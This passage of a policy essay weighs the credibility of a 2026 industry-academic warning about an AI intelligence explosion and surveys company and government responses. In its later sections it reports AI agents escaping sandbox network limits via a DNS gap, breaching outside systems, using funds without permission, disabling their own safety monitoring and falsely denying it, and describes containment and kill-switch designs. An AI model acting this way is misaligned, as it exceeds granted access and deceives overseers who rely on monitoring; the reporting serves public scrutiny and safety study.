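| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 50% | 20% |

In the last row, he is equally likely to sign either way, so his signature provides no evidence. A critic can therefore discount the signatures of Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz by showing that they would probably have signed anyway, without having to show that any of them is lying.

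The example also concerns only whether the evidence looks alarming, and alarming evidence can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion is 30% if the evidence is alarming and 10% if it isn't. If the probability of alarming evidence rose from 20% to 56%, the reader's estimate of an explosion would rise only from 14% to about 21%. METR found that even people with full access to Anthropic's data considered a wide range of answers plausible, so a modest change seems about right.

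### Three signatures on one paper

Co-authors read the same drafts and rely on the same sources, and each is more likely to sign if they know that respected people from other companies are signing. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. If three insiders decided independently, each with the probabilities in the first row of the table, their signatures would raise the reader's belief to about 97%.

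Suppose that after the first insider signs, each of the others has an 80% chance of signing if the evidence is alarming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Three signatures would then raise the reader's belief that the evidence is alarming to about 69%, compared with 56% for the first alone.

It also matters how many people declined to sign, which an author list doesn't show. On the first row's numbers, if Chan and Mindermann had invited 30 insiders, about three would have signed if there had been nothing alarming to see, and about 15 if there had been. Three signatures out of 30 would therefore be reassuring, but three out of four would support the warning.

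The agreement between rivals weakens some suspicions. Clark might like to make OpenAI look reckless, for example, but that can't explain why Pachocki signed. The agreement is no evidence against motives that the companies share, such as the need to convince investors that AI will be very powerful.

The academics are a better check on those. Greaves is a philosopher and gains little if OpenAI's valuation rises. But she and most of the other academics couldn't examine the companies' internal evidence, so they can't vouch for it. They also aren't a random sample. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive progress, and the sceptics were unlikely to become co-authors.

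Because Pachocki has authority over OpenAI's research, outsiders can compare his conduct with his warning, though that authority doesn't make him less biased. The comparison is less useful for Clark and Horvitz, who don't direct the training of models.

### Whether the warning is advertising

Most critics who questioned the companies' motives did so before the paper came out and were attacking industry warnings in general. Their arguments apply to the paper too, though some fit it badly.

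Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasted AI companies with cigarette makers. Tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss scientific evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research, which spread doubt about the danger. He argued that AI companies instead flood the public with talk of possible future risks.

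Critics had said much the same about the 2023 extinction statement. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* accepted that the risks were real. But it argued that the statement helped the companies by making the risks seem natural and inevitable, as if nobody were "choosing to build and profit from" the technology.

Warning that a product could endanger humanity does make it sound powerful. But if such warnings were mainly advertising, investors should have welcomed them, and Martin noted that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown. The fall is only partial evidence against the advertising theory, because investors may have been reacting to the prospect of less spending on AI. A warning without a call for restraint might not have hurt share prices. The theory therefore explains vague warnings about distant dangers better than it explains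 proposals to put auditors inside the companies.

Some industry leaders have an incentive to play down the risk. According to 底线思维, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, openly scorns talk of AI getting out of control and compares AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown in AI development could hurt its business. Anyone who discounts Pachocki's warning because of his job should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

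Another criticism applies even if the authors are sincere. Three weeks after the paper came out, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) responded in *Expert Comment* to the companies' warnings. They argued that the public funds and fuels AI and should demand more in return than promises of economic growth. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz could be right about the danger without having any special claim to decide who should bear it.

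### Rules that protect established companies

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. A few companies that each stand to gain a lot from a rule will lobby hard for it, while millions of customers who each lose a little won't bother to fight it. When an agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control, this is called *regulatory capture*.

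There were signs of this in AI before the paper came out. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies were lobbying for federal frontier-model rules to cover rivals such as Meta and SpaceXAI too. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the oversight that three company leaders wanted. Amodei favoured a federal agency that could block a model's release, Hassabis an industry-funded standards body, and Altman a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Their companies already had lawyers and security teams, which a newcomer would have to pay for.

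David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, suggested that Anthropic was using safety concerns to shield its business from competition, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei denied it. The dispute was about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic had declined to sign an industry letter against restricting them, whereas Microsoft signed it and OpenAI added its name later. The accusation therefore fits Anthropic, Clark's employer, better than OpenAI or Microsoft, where Pachocki and Horvitz work.

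Sacks also said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry as a whole may thrive even if some small companies in it can't afford the paperwork.

The lobbying that Palazzolo and Efrati described also has a more innocent explanation, which is that a rule covering only OpenAI and Anthropic could let less careful companies overtake them. And the paper's strictest measures would apply only to companies whose systems are especially good at AI research, so they would not cover an ordinary start-up.

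The presence of academics on the author list doesn't refute the capture theory, however. Yandle (1983) observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that bans on Sunday alcohol sales suited both Baptists, who supported them on principle, and bootleggers, who could sell more while the shops were shut. The Baptists were sincere, and their support made the law easier to defend. Hinton and Bengio could be just as sincere and still help the leading AI companies.

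DuPont's change of position on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, is a good test of how much such motives should count. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont resisted strict limits for more than a decade. In 1986, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, it announced its support for international limits, and in 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs.

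Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argued that DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, because they would create a market for more expensive substitutes that DuPont was well placed to produce. But CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol worked. DuPont's financial interest was a poor reason to doubt the chemistry, though it did justify examining the details of the rules.

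Scientists outside DuPont had discovered the danger and measured the ozone hole over Antarctica, so governments didn't have to trust the company. The AI warning is harder to check independently because AI companies hold most of the evidence about automated research. DuPont, however, had a substitute to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious replacement for automated research that a limit on it would help them sell.

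### A brake on Chinese rivals

底线思维 called a slowdown of the kind Pachocki proposed an "asymmetric brake" because American companies have the most computing power and capital, and would keep their lead if everyone slowed down. The commentator saw each safety proposal as a source of commercial power. Whoever ran international coordination, outside audits and mandatory standards would decide who could enter the market, which companies were certified and what the standards required. He argued that the United States and its allies had already used export controls and licences for chipmaking machines in this way.

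Anthropic has made the suspicion easier to believe. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, it argued that a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese developers back, and that they had stayed close to American developers by exploiting loopholes in US export controls and copying American models. A company that worries publicly about those loopholes isn't well placed to offer China a neutral slowdown. Anthropic's position is at least consistent, though, because a larger lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken.

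In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) wrote that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

The September paper fits the brake theory less well than Pachocki's essay does. Chan and colleagues want international agreements that would let countries slow down "without fear of falling behind". Many of their other proposals are for national laws, and an American law would restrict American companies first. A speed limit that applied only in the United States would help Chinese developers catch up. The proposals could work as a brake on China only through an international agreement with unfair terms, which China could refuse to sign.

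底线思维 also said there was no need to speculate about Pachocki's motives, because a slowdown would have the same effect even if he were entirely sincere. Its objection is therefore mainly about who would gain from the policy, and it gives little reason to doubt that AI progress could accelerate.

### The antitrust suit

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money. They want to represent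 other paying subscribers nationwide.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements like these. That could weaken their case, because American law requires them to show that the companies agreed to act together, not merely that they held similar views. Publicly answering a rival's proposal on the same day looks more like an agreement than making similar statements by coincidence would, but four people can also endorse the same proposal without making a deal.

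If the plaintiffs are right, agreement between the companies is weaker evidence of danger. If they all slowed down, the companies could spend less on computing while charging the same subscription fees, which would give them a shared motive for saying AI was moving too fast.

The September paper is hard to explain this way. Microsoft's chief scientific officer signed it, though Microsoft isn't a defendant. The authors also addressed governments, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts generally protect such requests from antitrust claims, even when competitors make them together. Companies planning to restrict competition quietly would also have little reason to ask for inspectors.

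The plaintiffs don't deny the danger either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private, self-serving agreements. He and the industry authors both want public oversight, but he trusts the companies far less.

Legal risk may also limit what insiders are willing to say to each other. A contributor to the legal site Lawfare argued in March that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages frontier companies from cooperating on safety. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, the Justice Department's head of antitrust said the department was monitoring collaboration in AI. A paper from a university programme, addressed to governments, was a relatively safe way for people at rival companies to agree in public.

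### Why they keep building it

Pachocki still leads research at a company that aims to automate its own researchers, and Clark's company is moving in the same direction. Critics can reasonably ask why the two would continue this work if they believed the warning.

The usual answer, which also lay behind the July letter, is that one company would achieve little by stopping alone. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) described an example from earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use.

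However, a leading research laboratory is harder to replace than a supplier. If OpenAI stopped training new models while its nearest rival was three months behind, the most advanced models might arrive up to three months later. That isn't much time, but it is about as long as a large training run takes. Stopping would also be far more convincing than signing a paper, because the company would probably lose staff, investors and much of its influence over what happened next. Even then, governments might still do nothing.

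Pachocki and Clark's continued work on building AI is weak evidence about what they believe, because someone who considered the danger real but thought stopping alone was pointless would behave much like someone who thought it exaggerated. Their continued work does weaken their claim to be acting against their own interests, since they still have their jobs and benefit if their companies succeed.

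Both Martin and Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) compare the companies' position to a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the strict version of that game, a company would do better to keep racing even if it knew its rival had slowed down. But Anthropic described different preferences in an essay that Lawfare quotes, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

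If that is true of all the companies, they are in what game theorists call an *assurance game*. Each would prefer that they all slow down, and races only because it doesn't trust the others to do so. Reliable inspections might then be enough to produce a slowdown. If the companies would rather race while their rivals hold back, inspections would catch cheating, but governments would also need penalties large enough to deter it.

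## What staff, companies and governments did from October to December 2026

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, and OpenAI had made it much harder for a model in training to reach the internet. But neither company had accepted a limit on how fast its models could improve, and governments had proposed more than they had enacted.

### Warnings after the paper

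In autumn 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about the risks. In its filing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it uses to decide what safeguards its models need.

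Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so Anthropic took more legal risk with this statement than its staff had with their posts on X. But shareholders who lose money are more likely to complain about a danger the company left out than one it exaggerated, which gives lawyers a reason to list more dangers rather than fewer. Anthropic also had something to gain, because a claim that research is about to accelerate can attract investors as well as worry regulators. Max Tegmark, a longtime campaigner on AI risk who chairs the institute, accused the company of boasting to prospective investors that recursive self-improvement was its "competitive advantage".

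METR had seen enough internal data to form its own view. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But they suggest that a company judging its own models could be months late to recognise that they have crossed a threshold.

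In *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that some of Anthropic's monitors were already based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team did not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It was shifting its effort towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

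The paper's best-known authors added less. 董 reported that Hinton drew attention to the paper on X on 3 October. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published pretraining-loss figures, which are probably more useful than another warning because outsiders can compare them with later figures. Clark and Horvitz are not known to have published comparable evidence after the paper came out.

### OpenAI's two pauses

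OpenAI paused some of its training twice in two months, both times because of security problems. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold.

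OpenAI's new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and the company said it would not pass this on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI had accepted a delay and an extra cost while its closest rival carried on, a small example of the problem described in the July letter.

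The second pause began on 20 September, after an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during a training task that involved searching for information. The agent found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that matches website names to numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failure of the kill switch.

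OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and blocked the route at two independent points.

The September paper appeared eight days into this pause. Pachocki co-wrote it, and it suggested that governments prepare to pause particular computing jobs. His company had just struggled to stop one. A regulator that had ordered a stop that week might have had to wait for the same faulty system.

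The pause had already started, so the paper can't have caused it. The pause also didn't test whether OpenAI would slow down because its research was accelerating. That is a harder commitment because an acceleration might look like success, with no obvious fault to fix or date to resume, whereas a containment failure is easy to recognise and engineers can resume work once they have fixed it.

### Offline training and a faster stop

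OpenAI described its new safety rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It wrote that during training it would depend mainly on containment and monitoring, because researchers could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, behind three barriers:

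- A *sandbox* restricts the files, tools and networks that a model can use.
- A *virtual machine*, a simulated computer, separates the work from the real computer underneath.
- Network controls cut off the whole group of computers from the internet.

Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers, so staff can find weaknesses first. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

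Staff can also stop jobs through a central system called Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each experiment. Output also stops if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions to run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

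This is a large improvement on September's delay of two and a half hours, but that delay included the time people spent working out what had happened, while the 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order. Even 35 seconds is long for a large group of agents. OpenAI put 10,000 of them to work on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, and a group that size would do as much work in 35 seconds as one agent would in about 97 hours.

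The isolation mostly ends when employees begin using a model for their ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's source code, internal infrastructure and staff Slack messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It tests the model's behaviour beforehand, partly by replaying records of past work by its coding agent, Codex, and then monitors everything the model does. Employees who use Codex must generally also use an automatic reviewer that sends back potentially dangerous actions.

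OpenAI has gone a long way towards meeting the paper's request for isolation, but mainly during training. Much of the automation of AI research presumably depends on models that can edit real code and use the company's systems. Isolating those models as strictly would make them less useful, so it would be a bigger concession.

### Permission to continue

On 28 September, the day the paper came out, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level and are hard to predict.

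In the guidelines, OpenAI linked the need for such documentation to *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki's essay from three weeks earlier. The coinciding dates do not by themselves show that OpenAI was responding to its chief scientist's paper.

By November OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment and another before public release. It said it would stop training or withhold a model if the evidence was insufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano joined in September, oversees them.

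Chan and colleagues want governments to consider the same kind of condition, but OpenAI still sets the standard, produces the evidence and decides whether that evidence is good enough. Christiano's committee could make the reviews more demanding, but it can't stop OpenAI's rivals from using a weaker test, which might tempt OpenAI to weaken its own. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unsafe development, so outsiders have some reason to want conditions that a company can't remove by itself.

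### Published cases of misbehaviour

Chan and colleagues also want information about incidents to reach governments and other developers. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June.

In one case, a model in training got past the access controls on a government statistics website to collect data, and used test cryptocurrency without permission. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when people disagree. OpenAI says it also looks for incidents itself.

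On 20 October OpenAI described two more worrying cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards in OpenAI's plan for models that leave the sandbox, along with alignment and automatic filters for dangerous requests. If an agent can switch off a monitor while trying to finish an ordinary task, the monitor may fail even when nobody is attacking it and the agent has no hidden plan.

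The nineteen cases can help researchers study how misbehaviour happens, but they are much less useful for estimating how common it is, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Earlier in September, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had called for a law requiring companies to give prompt written notice when their models break through another organisation's security and gain significant access to protected systems. Such a law would presumably have required OpenAI to tell Australia much sooner.

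### Outside assessors

The companies' actions most closely matched the paper's requests on embedded auditors. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR staff access similar to its employees'. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations. The terms of the two companies' arrangements differ somewhat.

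| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate its work, with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | A secure environment on site, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
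| Confidential material | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact it |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should not hold shares in the company | Assessors disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods |

The French technology site Clubic made the missing veto its headline. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators. That is true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic could still redact evidence, and it removed most of METR's best evidence from the November assessment of Anthropic's research pace. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

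Those conditions help readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but they don't let another researcher repeat the analysis. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They carried out about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

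METR based its estimate largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

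A government relying on this work would therefore know that progress at Anthropic had probably sped up, but not by how much. At 1.4 times the old speed, a year brings about 17 months of progress, and at 1.9 times it brings almost 23. A regulator trying to enforce a limit on the speed of progress would need a more precise answer than METR could get, even though METR had access that few outsiders have ever had.

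METR now has a role at both companies, which should make them easier to compare, but a mistake in its methods could affect both assessments. The companies invited their assessors in, whereas a nuclear plant has to accept its inspectors. A company could presumably end the arrangement after a damaging report, so an assessor might hesitate to publish one.

METR's team arrived nearly seven weeks before the September paper appeared, so the paper wasn't the reason it came. Anthropic instead linked its October announcement to a commitment in Amodei's September essay. It said it had also signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

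### Requests that remained unmet

No company had adopted a limit on how fast its AI capabilities could grow. OpenAI's pauses were temporary. Its new reviews assess whether a model is safe enough, regardless of how fast it improved, so a company could pass every review and still double its pace of progress each year.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI listed pacing as one of its three policy goals and said it would soon make specific proposals. It wanted companies to act together while governments changed incentives, helped with monitoring and encouraged cooperation between countries. The figures that Pachocki and Kaplan published could help with measurement, but a limit also needs a specific number and someone to enforce it.

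No company had adopted the standard reports that Chan and colleagues want. Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, and OpenAI has published its ratio of agent workdays to human workdays. A regulator couldn't use these figures to tell which company had automated more. Each company can also change its method or stop publishing.

There was also no outside control over computing jobs. OpenAI's own staff operate Control Room. The company could presumably carry out a government's order quickly, but it has no obligation to keep the system running or let outsiders test it. International verification had made even less progress, because companies can't negotiate agreements between countries and there was no agreement for them to comply with.

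The pauses, resident evaluators and automation figures all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft is not known to have taken equivalent steps in its own AI research that autumn. If its models aren't among the best at AI research, the paper's strictest proposals might not apply to it, but that would mean Horvitz had asked for rules that would apply mainly to other companies.

### Lobbying and campaign money

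OpenAI's official lobbying position moved closer to the paper's during 2026. In September, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before the end of its session. The rules would include common tests, independent assessments and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He also endorsed four California bills awaiting Newsom's signature. One would set up a process for recognising independent organisations that assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. The other two concerned children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

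Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, but the company had declined to endorse it before Newsom signed it in 2025.

Some of the new position also suits OpenAI. Lehane, like Chan and colleagues, wanted the rules to apply only to a few well-resourced laboratories. He also said that states should converge on similar rules for Congress to adopt later, which would spare OpenAI from complying with many different state laws. Still, a company trying to avoid all oversight would be unlikely to ask for independent assessments and a way to measure its progress towards automating research.

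Lehane wrote that OpenAI "should not pursue" fully autonomous recursive self-improvement unless it could do so safely. This fits OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher only if people actually keep supervising the work. With enough automation, supervision could shrink to approving proposals that nobody has time to examine, and it would be hard to say when the company had exceeded the limit Lehane described.

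Anthropic's position drew more criticism. In October, Politico reported on a leaked draft of a federal bill from the company. The Future of Life Institute says experts overwhelmingly criticised the draft for weakening state laws and failing to protect adequately against catastrophes. The institute was campaigning against Anthropic, so its summary isn't neutral, and a draft may change before anyone introduces it. But the accusation fits a dispute in American AI policy, ongoing since 2025, over whether a federal law should add to state rules or replace them.

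On 18 November, the institute publicised a statement calling on people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. In October, Hugging Face had been in early talks with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators.

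Tegmark called Anthropic the "most guilty" of the AI companies because its executives warned about recursive self-improvement while the company pursued it as fast as possible. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wanted Anthropic to stop immediately and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. That goes much further than Chan and colleagues, who don't call for an immediate halt. Some of this criticism could also apply to OpenAI, which aims to build automated AI researchers, though it says they would work under human supervision.

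In September, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic's filing is hard to reconcile with "if at all", because the company expects to reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration imminently and so has decided to pursue self-improvement at least that far. The filing may still be consistent with pursuing it "very carefully".

Brockman, OpenAI's president, had backed Leading the Future, the fund that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, while Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms and that groups in favour of AI safety did well.

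Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public call for oversight, but Brockman's support for Leading the Future is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Brockman spent his own money, so this isn't direct evidence of the company's policy. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a strict bill would notice that OpenAI's president had helped fund a campaign against someone who had sponsored one, and that would still be a deterrent even though Pachocki signed the paper.

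### The United States

No government action that autumn has a known link to the September paper. By then, many officials were responding to the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and Amodei, Altman and others had already made similar requests.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas could give legislators some of the information Chan and colleagues want before any new reporting law exists. For example, a committee could demand a company's records on how much of its research is automated, but a single set of records wouldn't replace regular reports in a common format.

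Transformer thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. It doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so new members may not feel that voters elected them to regulate AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

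The narrower ban covers the paper's subject, but Chan and colleagues instead want governments to measure the automation of research and limit it if necessary. A ban would first need a legal definition of recursive self-improvement. AI systems already write most of the leading companies' code, so a broad definition might outlaw ordinary programming tools, while a narrow one might allow almost everything until people no longer took part in the work. The reports that Chan and colleagues recommend would help legislators choose a definition.

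### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest existing powers, which came into force on 2 August, eight weeks before the paper appeared. It can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

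On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The reported reason was containment. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission had reportedly already asked how the companies contained and tested their models. Winter, the paper's second author, advises the EU's AI Office, but that alone doesn't show that the paper played any part.

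The investigations could settle whether the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, as some lawyers argue. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over an intelligence explosion inside a company before it released a model. If the Commission wins, companies could face European scrutiny of work they had considered internal, and Chan and colleagues' proposals on internal deployment would have some legal force without a new law.

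### Britain and China

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be close to AI improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

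The compact overlaps with much of the paper, including on reports and auditors. But Burnham is not known to have cited the paper, and many other proposals contained the same ideas by then. The compact's announced subjects do not include a speed limit or a way to verify a slowdown. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Agreement among the G20 would be valuable because the group includes both the United States and China. But it could take a long time, and British companies and laboratories would have no new duties in the meantime.

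The Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an essay in November called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

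Chan and colleagues had arranged a Chinese translation of their warning, and the essay uses their central term, "intelligence explosion". That isn't enough to link the essay to the warning, since Good coined the term about 60 years earlier and Chinese media had covered several other warnings that autumn. The essay matters more as a sign that concern about an intelligence explosion had reached an official Chinese publication. Only two months earlier, 底线思维 had dismissed Pachocki's proposed slowdown as a way to hold China back.

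China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Standards that apply from training onward could cover internal deployment, which most existing laws do not. Even with such standards, a slowdown with the United States would require each country to check how the other was using its chips.
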